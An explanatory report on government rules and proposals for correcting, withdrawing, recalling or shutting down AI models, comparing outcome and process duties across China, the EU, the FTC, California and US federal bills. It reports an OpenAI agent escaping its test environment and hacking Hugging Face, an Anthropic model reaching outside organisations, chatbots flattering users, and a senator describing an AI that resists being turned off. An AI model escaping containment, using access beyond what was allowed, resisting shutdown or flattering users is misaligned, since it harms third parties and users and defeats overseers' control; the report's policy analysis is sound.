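Some governments already require AI companies to correct, withdraw or delete models, and others have proposed to. Some of their rules require a particular method, such as retraining. Others impose an outcome duty, which requires a result, such as the model never repeating a dangerous answer, or a process duty, which requires steps, such as testing the model and filing a report. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose again after retraining, its developer has broken an outcome duty however hard it tried, but has broken a process duty only if it skipped a step.

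### China's three-month deadline

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for services that generate text, images and other content. Article 15 required providers to filter output that broke the rules, whether they noticed it themselves or a user reported it. Within three months, they also had to prevent the model from generating it again, by methods such as "optimization training", meaning further training.

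The draft's three-month deadline would have applied very often, because the draft required generated content to be true and accurate, as well as banning content that threatened the state. If a user reported that a chatbot had made up a film's release date, the company would have had three months to stop the chatbot from repeating the mistake, however people worded the question.

Seven government bodies issued the final rules in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, make corrections through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. The final rules dropped the draft's three-month deadline and its explicit requirement to prevent repetition. They also replaced the duty to ensure that output is true with a duty to take effective measures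 to make it more accurate and reliable.

Chinese regulators do measure results, but as rates. A technical standard from February 2024, which they use to assess services, requires acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a test of at least 1,000 questions. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Developers can test for this, but a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and the April draft would have made developers eliminate faults of that kind one by one.

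### Correcting false statements about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay". A company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. The company must correct the data but can choose how. A clerk can replace a wrong address in a customer database in a few seconds.

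In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking everything else ChatGPT might write about that person.

noyb filed a second complaint in Norway in March 2025, over a much worse error. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons. The false story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story. noyb still wanted the authority to make OpenAI delete the false statement and fine-tune the model, so it was asking for a specific method as well as a result. These complaints reflect noyb's reading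 of the GDPR, and a regulator or court may read it differently.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. One condition for lifting the order was that people could have false statements about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted. OpenAI told the authority that correction was impossible for the time being and introduced a deletion procedure. The authority accepted this substitute, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

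European authorities have also disagreed about whether a model contains anything to correct. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights do not store personal data, so people's data rights apply only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the answer depends on the model. Under Hamburg's view, a company could probably satisfy someone like Holmen with a filter that reliably blocks the false story. If the weights do contain personal data, a filter may not be enough, because it would leave the data in place.

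### A demand for recall procedures

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about the harm chatbots can do to vulnerable people. *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, lists five cases from the letter, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes.

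The letter focused on chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the attorneys general wanted safety tests, independent audits, named executives who would be responsible, and a permanent warning on the screen where people type. They also wanted companies to publish "detection and response timelines" and to have "well-documented recall procedures with provable track records of success".

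Most of these demands concern process, but a record of success requires results, and few AI companies could prove they have one. The best-known candidate is probably OpenAI's rollback of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Companies can more easily meet the demand for timelines, because it does not commit them to a repair.

The letter itself has no legal force, but the attorneys general argued that existing state laws may already cover such chatbots, including laws against selling defective products, deceiving consumers and failing to warn of risks. A company that ignored the letter would risk a lawsuit under those laws, and a court would decide whether the lack of a recall procedure mattered.

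### What regulators ordered over Grok's images

In the first days of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images from photographs of real women and children, and Grok posted the images publicly on X. Regulators responded with powers they already had. On 2 January India's information technology ministry gave X 72 hours to deal with the unlawful images, review Grok's safeguards and report back. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok about a week later, and Malaysia's regulator said it would keep the block until X had effective safeguards. On 16 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations under their online platform laws.

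India's ministry asked for steps and a report, and Bonta demanded a result. Malaysia's block left xAI to decide how to satisfy the regulator. xAI could respond to all of them without retraining Grok, and the changes it announced limited a feature. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and said it would block such images wherever they were illegal.

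Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January. In early February, Reuters reported that Grok had still produced sexualised images in most of its reporters' attempts, even when they told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. The regulators had got a quick response, but the new limits did not reliably stop the model from making these images.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU's AI Act

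The AI Act defines the withdrawal of an AI system as any measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines a recall as any measure aimed at the "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system. Switching off a hosted model would count as a recall because it disables the model's use.

Article 20 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. A provider with reason to believe its system breaks the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

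Article 79 lets national authorities enforce this. An authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority chooses. Trying to fix the system is not enough, but a company that cannot repair a biased hiring model in time can comply by taking it off the market.

Under Article 82, if a system meets all the act's requirements but is still dangerous, the authority must make the company take measures to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk". Read literally, this would require companies to remove the risk completely, though an authority could presumably accept a restriction on how people use the system.

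The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them to 2027 and 2028, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German article on the Commission's powers.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents under Article 91 and test models under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk that the Commission's tests have revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

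Cornelißen adds that the Commission would normally talk to the provider first. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. So a company could promise a stricter filter and regular tests instead of repairing the weights.

The act's definition of recall covers AI systems made available to deployers, the organisations that use them, while Article 93 refers to recalling a model. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it is unclear whether the developer would have to try to disable copies that others have downloaded or only stop offering the file.

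### The Commission's warning to AI companies

On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned recalls over particular incidents. He considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises companies that build products on one model to make sure they can switch to another.

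The inquiries followed incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A model from Anthropic gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October.

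By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin cites lawyers who think this means the act covers neither incident. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act uses that phrase for planned trials, and it is doubtful that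 it includes an agent escaping by accident.

If the model in such an incident is still in testing, there is also nothing to withdraw or recall, because the public has no access to it. The Commission would have to ask for better containment instead, and its power to request measures against a serious risk might cover that.

### Companion chatbots and the June restrictions on Claude

Some of the chatbots that worried the attorneys general are companions, designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. Bernstein (2026) treats them as a threat to public health, particularly for children, and proposes an alternative to outright bans that includes recalls. The proposal, *From bans to recalls*, was published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and no legislature has to act on it.

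A ban on companion chatbots for children would cover every such product, including harmless ones, while a recall usually concerns a particular product with a known danger and can end when the company offers a safer version. Users may not see the difference on the first day, because either can stop the chatbot from working. To recall a companion chatbot, a regulator would have to decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start the recall and how much evidence of improvement is enough to end it. Some users are also strongly attached to the character they talk to, and a refund wouldn't replace it.

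The US government caused Anthropic to shut down a leading model, Claude Fable 5, without using a recall law. Its June 2026 restriction applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not apply it selectively, so everyone lost access. Cornelißen writes that the restrictions also covered Claude Mythos 5, and cites the episode as evidence of how quickly customers can lose a model.

### Orders to delete a model

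The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and made companies destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used some customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. According to the FTC, the company had misled people about when the app would apply face recognition to their photos. In 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete the face data it had collected without proper consent, along with any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly from its users' face data.

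In 2022 the FTC settled a similar case with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected data from children without their parents' permission. The company had to delete the data and any models built with it. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face recognition system, along with the models developed from them, and barred it from using the technology for surveillance in its shops for five years.

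These orders avoid the problem of unlearning because they required the companies to delete the whole model. Each order binds only the company it names. The models were also far smaller and more specialised than a chatbot. Deleting a general model because a small part of its training data was unlawful would be a much harsher penalty, and it would remove a service that millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

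European data protection authorities may have a similar power. The European Data Protection Board wrote in a December 2024 opinion that an authority could order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that was impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The authority would have to show that such an order was proportionate.

### California's change of approach

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability for the most powerful models in 2024. The legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and use of the model and any versions derived from it.

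The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed this requirement after developers of open-weight models objected that they could not switch off other people's copies. The final text covered only models and derived versions that the developer controlled. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might depend on the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

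A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. According to TechBriefly (2025), large AI companies have to publish documents about their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't specifically require developers to repair or withdraw a model after a dangerous failure.

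California legislators proposed shutdown rules again on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and require companies to have emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. The bills may change considerably. If the final version requires only a plan, it will require less than SB 1047 did, because a company can write a plan without showing that it works.

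### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, suspend or throttle (slow down or limit) their most powerful systems, and to report incidents.

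The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use this capacity against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the department would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Monique Bhargava notes that the bill also covers companies that build systems on top of other firms' models. These companies would need the developer's help because the model itself has to support the controls. But the bill applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, so Bhargava doubts it would reach an ordinary business using ChatGPT. She expects some opposition because the controls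 would be costly to build and existing systems may lack them. Some companies are already asking AI suppliers for similar controls in their contracts.

The bill had not become law by early December.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more detailed proposal. In June 2026 they released a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with state laws. In July they introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is H.R. 9925 according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

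The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this risk narrowly. A single incident would have to threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to help somebody make a weapon in a way public sources could not, commit a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that recommended dangerous doses to one patient at a time would not qualify, however many patients it harmed.

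The Secretary could tailor an order to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, or apply it only while certain safeguards were missing. The order would have to explain where the danger came from and what would end the restrictions. It would also have to describe any corrective action the developer could take to remove the imminent risk. But the Secretary could issue the order without knowing of any such action, so the government could stop a model that nobody knew how to repair.

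The procedure would begin with a provisional order, normally after the developer had been given notice and a chance to correct the problem. Suppose the Secretary served one on 1 March:

- The developer could ask for a hearing until 11 March.
- If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by 10 April.
- The provisional order would expire on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order.
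- A final order would last for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk existed.

The Secretary would have to lift an order once the model no longer posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

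Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover versions of the model that had been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would extend to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. This addresses a gap in ordinary recalls, where a changed product may no longer match the recalled one. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. It would probably not bind a stranger who had downloaded an open-weight model months earlier and was running it alone.

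The bill would also bar all officials, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Under the bill, if the government had relied on that ground for its June restrictions on Claude, it would have needed an order with written reasons and a way to get a hearing.

For less urgent problems, the July text relies on outside assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. If the assessor recommended corrective actions, the developer would have 14 days to report what it had done or planned to do, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether this was enough. The text sets penalties for failing to send these reports but none specifically for failing to carry out a recommendation,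 although the Commerce Department could make some corrections mandatory through rules. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

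The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do much of the testing. This puts the burden on the developer before release, rather than on whoever discovers a fault afterwards, as a recall does. An approved model could still have faults, so the government would also need a way to deal with those that appear in use.

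Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" when the danger is serious and immediate. According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would work inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would have few of the bill's other tools for getting the developer to improve it.

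The proposals also differ on whether federal law would override state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers in several areas, including reporting serious incidents. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by Senate negotiators that would also override state AI laws, require companies to take reasonable care, and let the government block unsafe models. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to satisfy California's rules as well as federal ones.

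### Methods, results and processes compared

Very few of these texts specify how a developer should change a model. Only China's rules mention further training, and the final version lists it as an example. Where regulators can demand a result, they usually let the company comply by restricting or withdrawing the model. The main exception is the GDPR's right to correction, because removing a false statement does not give a person the accurate one they asked for. Even so, Italy's regulator accepted deletion when OpenAI said it could not make corrections.

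| Rule or proposal | Method named | Result demanded | Steps required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's April 2023 draft | Filters and further training | No repetition after three months | Act on users' reports | Replaced by the final rules |
| China's final rules | Further training, as an example | Correction of illegal content | Stop, remove and report it | In force since August 2023 |
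| GDPR right to correction | None | Accurate personal data | Answer requests, normally within a month | In force |
| Attorneys general's letter | None | A proven record of successful recalls | Tests, audits, warnings, published timelines | No legal force of its own |
| AI Act, Article 20 | None | The system complies or leaves use | Investigate dangers and tell the authorities | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 93 | None | The provider complies, reduces the risk, or restricts, withdraws or recalls the model | Carry out the Commission's request | Enforceable since August 2026 |
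| FTC deletion orders | Deletion | The data and model no longer exist | Set by each order | Binding on the companies named |
| California's SB 1047 | Full shutdown | A working shutdown capability | Safety plans and audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | None | None for individual faults | Publish safety practices, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Throttling, suspension or shutdown | A working ability to do each | Report incidents | Introduced |
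| FRONTIER Act, July text | Set by each emergency order | No imminent catastrophic risk | Assessments and incident reports | Since revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act | None | Approval before release | Independent testing | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | None | Models meet government standards | Safety plans, government tests, incident reports | Discussion draft |

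## Did the belief that AI can be edited like code shape these rules?

A rule that orders a company to correct an AI model by a certain date doesn't by itself show that the lawmaker who wrote it thought of the model as code. A lawmaker who understands training perfectly well might write the same rule to make companies test their models more carefully before release. The word "recall" isn't evidence of that belief either, because a company can recall a product it doesn't know how to repair.

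Better evidence would come from sponsors' explanations, exchanges at hearings, responses to consultations, and drafts that changed after technical advice. The evidence would be direct if a drafter gave easy repair as a reason for a rule, or dropped a duty after learning that nobody can edit a model that way. It would be circumstantial if a duty made sense only if repair were easy and had no other good explanation.

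Some measures are too old to have been shaped by the belief that AI can be edited like code. The EU's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected goes back to a 1995 directive, whose drafters had databases in mind and were right about how to correct them. Complaints about ChatGPT later applied this right to a technology that did not exist in 1995.

### China's three-month deadline

China's draft rules of April 2023 are the most likely to have been shaped by the belief that AI can be edited like code, because they gave companies three months to stop a model from ever repeating banned content. But the draft named further training as a way to do this. Sun and Zeng point out in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the draft also separated the data used for pre-training from the data used for "optimization", its unusual term for fine-tuning. People who thought that programmers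 write a model's rules are unlikely to have drafted it this way. If the drafters were mistaken, their mistake was closer to believing that training can permanently remove a behavior from a model.

They may also have adapted the duty from older rules. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a 2019 regulation that required online platforms to "optimize" their recommendation systems so that lists of popular topics showed politically desirable content. A platform can delete a post or reorder a list, and officials used to regulating platforms may have expected similar control over a model. The regulator had long experience of controlling online content but limited technical expertise, so it relied on outside specialists, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation. Most of their advice is private, so outsiders cannot check what they said about retraining.

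Observers interpreted the three-month deadline differently. The newsletter ChinaTalk called it a grace period. In DigiChina's collection of expert reactions, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies predicted that the rules would at first serve mainly as a deterrent. He thought they would force more than 20 Chinese companies and organisations to find new ways to keep their models politically acceptable, since the old method of blocking keywords would not work. On either interpretation, officials could have chosen three months without thinking that retraining was easy.

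Recent incidents also put pressure on the drafters. Sun and Zeng mention data leaks, fraud, and foreign cases of defamation and of suicide after conversations with chatbots, which Chinese media had reported widely.

The final rules, published in July, dropped the deadline. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, call the deadline "controversial" and write that the revised rules drew on industry feedback and took more account of technical limits. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) explains that companies would have had to fine-tune models outside their normal development schedule, including old ones they still supported. The burden would have been greatest for open-source developers. Before the revision, Sun and Zeng warned that businesses using open-source models might find retraining difficult or impossible,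 because many contributors modify such models in turn and often don't disclose the training data.

The regulator proposed a duty, then dropped it after specialists objected that it was impractical. Officials may have overestimated what retraining can do, but none of these accounts quotes an official explaining why the deadline was removed. The China Project says only that consultation with industry was the likely reason for the softer wording.

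*China's censors back down on generative AI*, from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, gives other reasons. American export controls had made advanced chips harder to obtain, and the regulator's emphasis on security conflicted with the government's economic and geopolitical aims. The ministries for economic planning and for science also co-issued the final rules, and they might have wanted to remove an expensive duty even if they thought companies could meet it. The evidence that officials expected too much of retraining is therefore circumstantial, and nothing suggests that they thought of a model as code.

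### The attorneys general's demand for recalls

The American attorneys general who demanded recall procedures in December 2025 also knew something about training. In the copy of their letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, they write that flattering chatbots produce answers that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of better ones. This is a reasonable account of how rewards can go wrong, and it doesn't attribute the problem to a faulty line of code.

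The rest of their definition follows, almost word for word, OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o update that it rolled back in April 2025. The drafters had probably read OpenAI's account, and the quick rollback may have encouraged them to expect successful recalls from other companies.

In their final request, the attorneys general urged the companies only "to work to mitigate the problem", according to Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site. A headline can easily make this sound like a belief that the problem can be completely fixed. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) has "fix" in its title, but the article says the attorneys general wanted companies to mitigate the harm.

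The attorneys general based their letter on consumer law, which explains the recall demand better than a belief that AI can be edited like code. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday said in the Connecticut Attorney General's press release that companies must "ensure products are safe before going to market". The attorneys general also asked companies to notify people who had received harmful answers, which Storyboard18 (2025) compared to the notices companies send after a data breach. The drafters seem to have collected remedies from several areas of law they already knew, and they wanted them quickly because of the deaths listed in the letter.

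The request for recall procedures with a proven record is only weak circumstantial evidence of a belief in easy repair. It assumes that recalls can succeed, but a company could successfully recall a chatbot by switching it off, without repairing it.

### A recall meant to be hard to meet

At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an unusually clear reason for AI recalls that was nearly the opposite of a belief that repair is easy. He told senators that the internal workings of language models "remain a mystery", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He wanted the government to recall systems that broke certain rules, for anything from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. He said it would be "no excuse" for developers to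 object that preventing this is too hard because the models have no notion of truth.

He estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies trying to build AI with general human abilities, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science. He argued that government research could not compete with that, but that a company might go out of business if it had to withdraw its system until it could show that the fault would never recur. The company would therefore have a strong reason to find out how its system worked or, if it couldn't, to build one that it did understand.

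Lawyers call such rules technology-forcing because they demand something the industry can't yet do in order to make it learn how. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by 90 percent within about five years, although carmakers had no proven way to do it. Officials postponed some deadlines, but by 1975 carmakers were fitting catalytic converters to most new American cars. So a rule that demands something not yet possible is poor evidence that the people who wrote it thought it was already possible.

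Russell's version is harder to apply than the car rules because engineers can measure exhaust, but no test can show that a model will never repeat a fault. Russell said he preferred mathematical guarantees, which nobody can yet give for the general behaviour of a large language model. He also praised nuclear regulators for tightening their standard from one major accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million. A recall rule based on a rate like this would be much easier to apply to AI than one requiring that a fault never recur.

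The two senators leading the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had both been state attorneys general. When the witnesses mentioned recalls, Blumenthal said he had been frustrated that many consumers ignored them, and that an AI recall would need "teeth". He compared safety research to the development of seat belts and air bags, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect. Earlier he had described an AI system that was "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". That sounds like the belief that AI can be edited like code, but he was describing a danger, and no senator asked how a company would repair a model.

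Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had another reason for supporting a way to recall or modify models. He expected that developers would sometimes test a model and wrongly conclude it was safe. This reason applies even if the only possible remedy is to withdraw the model.

### Inherited wording and technical definitions

The AI Act's duty to correct, withdraw or recall a system comes from a 2008 EU decision that set out standard clauses for future product laws. One clause requires a manufacturer whose product breaks the rules to bring it into line, or "to withdraw it or recall it, if appropriate". The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used almost the same words for AI systems, and defined a recall as getting a system back from its users.

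Lawmakers then adapted the template to software. The final act adds disabling a system to the list of remedies, and its definition of recall includes taking a system out of service. These changes suggest that the drafters recognized that users can't return a hosted system to its maker, but they don't show what anyone believed about repairing one. The act's introductory text shows that the drafters knew how AI differs from ordinary programs, because it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

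California's SB 1047 was even more explicit, and its drafters clearly did not think that a programmer could fix a model by correcting a line of code. The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts, and fine-tuning as changing the weights by exposing the model to more data. The bill also required developers to consider what might happen if somebody removed a model's safeguards or connected it to new tools.

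They did change the shutdown requirement after developers said they could not switch off other people's copies. This is good evidence that technical advice can change a rule, but the advice was about who controls the copies, not whether anyone can repair a model.

When the legislature returned to the subject in 2025, a committee proposed requiring developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model they controlled. Bennett (2025) stresses in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* that the amendment, unlike SB 1047, would not require them to have this ability. The analysis attributes the lighter approach to the governor's veto of SB 1047 and the recommendations of an expert group he had convened. It doesn't discuss whether developers can correct a faulty model.

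### Companies' own talk of fixes

Officials also hear about repair from the companies. In July 2023, four days before the Senate hearing, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. One commitment was to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in AI systems. In its fact sheet, the White House said that some issues might remain after release and that good reporting would allow them to be "found and fixed quickly".

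This is direct evidence that a belief in quick repair helped justify an AI policy, but it is limited because the commitment was voluntary and AI systems include ordinary code, which engineers can often fix quickly. The fact sheet did not distinguish between a leak in a website and a behavior learned in a model's weights. That omission may have been for brevity rather than from a misunderstanding.

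An accurate statement in Amodei's testimony could also leave the impression that AI can be edited like code. He told senators that a company that controls a model can "alter the model", revoke a user's access and change what the model is willing to do. This is true of hosted models, but he didn't say there how well such changes work. He was more careful elsewhere, saying that Anthropic gave its model written principles but "It doesn't mean the model will follow the principles." Hawley replied that he wasn't sure what it meant to tell a model not to produce misinformation, and Amodei explained that the company did it through training.

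A senator who remembered only the first statement, or anyone who read xAI's announcement that it had fixed a bug in Grok, could reasonably have concluded that companies can correct their models at will. The attorneys general used OpenAI's wording, which shows that companies' accounts reach the people who write demands. It is harder to establish whether those people also come to share the companies' optimism about repair.

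### Can a metaphor change a policy preference?

Even if officials don't think a model is code, calling its faults "bugs" might push them towards certain rules. In the best-known test of this idea, in 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. One version called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city, but both gave the same statistics.

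About three quarters of the participants who had read about a beast then proposed stronger law enforcement for Addison, compared with a little over half of those who had read about a virus. The virus group was more likely to propose social reforms. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most participants pointed to the statistics. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, which suggests that an earlier metaphor influenced how people interpreted the rest.

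Later results were less clear. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that added a version of the report without either metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphors. In two of the experiments they also asked people's opinions beforehand. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, so the old answer options no longer divided people well. They found an effect again with updated materials. These studies support at most a modest effect that depends on the subject, the wording and the choice of answers.

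Research on AI addresses this question less directly. Markus Langer and colleagues found in 2022 that people judged the same system differently when it was called an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence, but the study measured perceptions, not support for laws. Hou and colleagues found in their experiments that human-like wording hardly changed people's views of AI. No published experiment seems to have tested whether describing the same AI failure as a bug, a bad habit or a defective product changes which legal duty people support.

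Such an experiment would be easy to run on the public, but its results would apply less well to legislators, who work on a bill for months and hear from lawyers, companies and campaigners who use competing metaphors. A single word in a short text probably affects them less, although an early metaphor could still influence which experts they invite.

### When people think AI can't be fixed

Some people want stronger government powers because they doubt that anyone can repair a model. At the 2023 hearing, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned senators that people could cheaply fine-tune published models to produce disinformation. "I don't know how to fix this," he said. When Blumenthal invited suggestions, Bengio proposed that the government stop companies from releasing more large models of this kind. Amodei agreed that the largest open models were heading in a dangerous direction, because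 a developer can't change a model or cut off its users after releasing it.

Bengio recommended prevention because he saw no way to fix the problem, which is direct evidence that beliefs about repair influenced a proposal. He also wanted licences that would require developers to assess and reduce potential harm, but he did not tie this to doubts about repair. Blumenthal already favoured licensing before the witnesses spoke, so their testimony did not create his support. He did say their written statements had reinforced his fears.

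The belief has a weaker link to shutdown laws. A shutdown works whether or not anyone can repair the model, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model even if it knew of no corrective action. Yet a legislator who thinks models can be repaired, but only slowly, would also want that power in an emergency. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach is enough to explain the timing of the AI Kill Switch Act.

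In the following table, "none" means that the available records contain no evidence of influence, not that they rule it out.

| Measure | Evidence that a belief in easy repair shaped it | Better-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Direct, for quick repair in general | Practices borrowed from software security |
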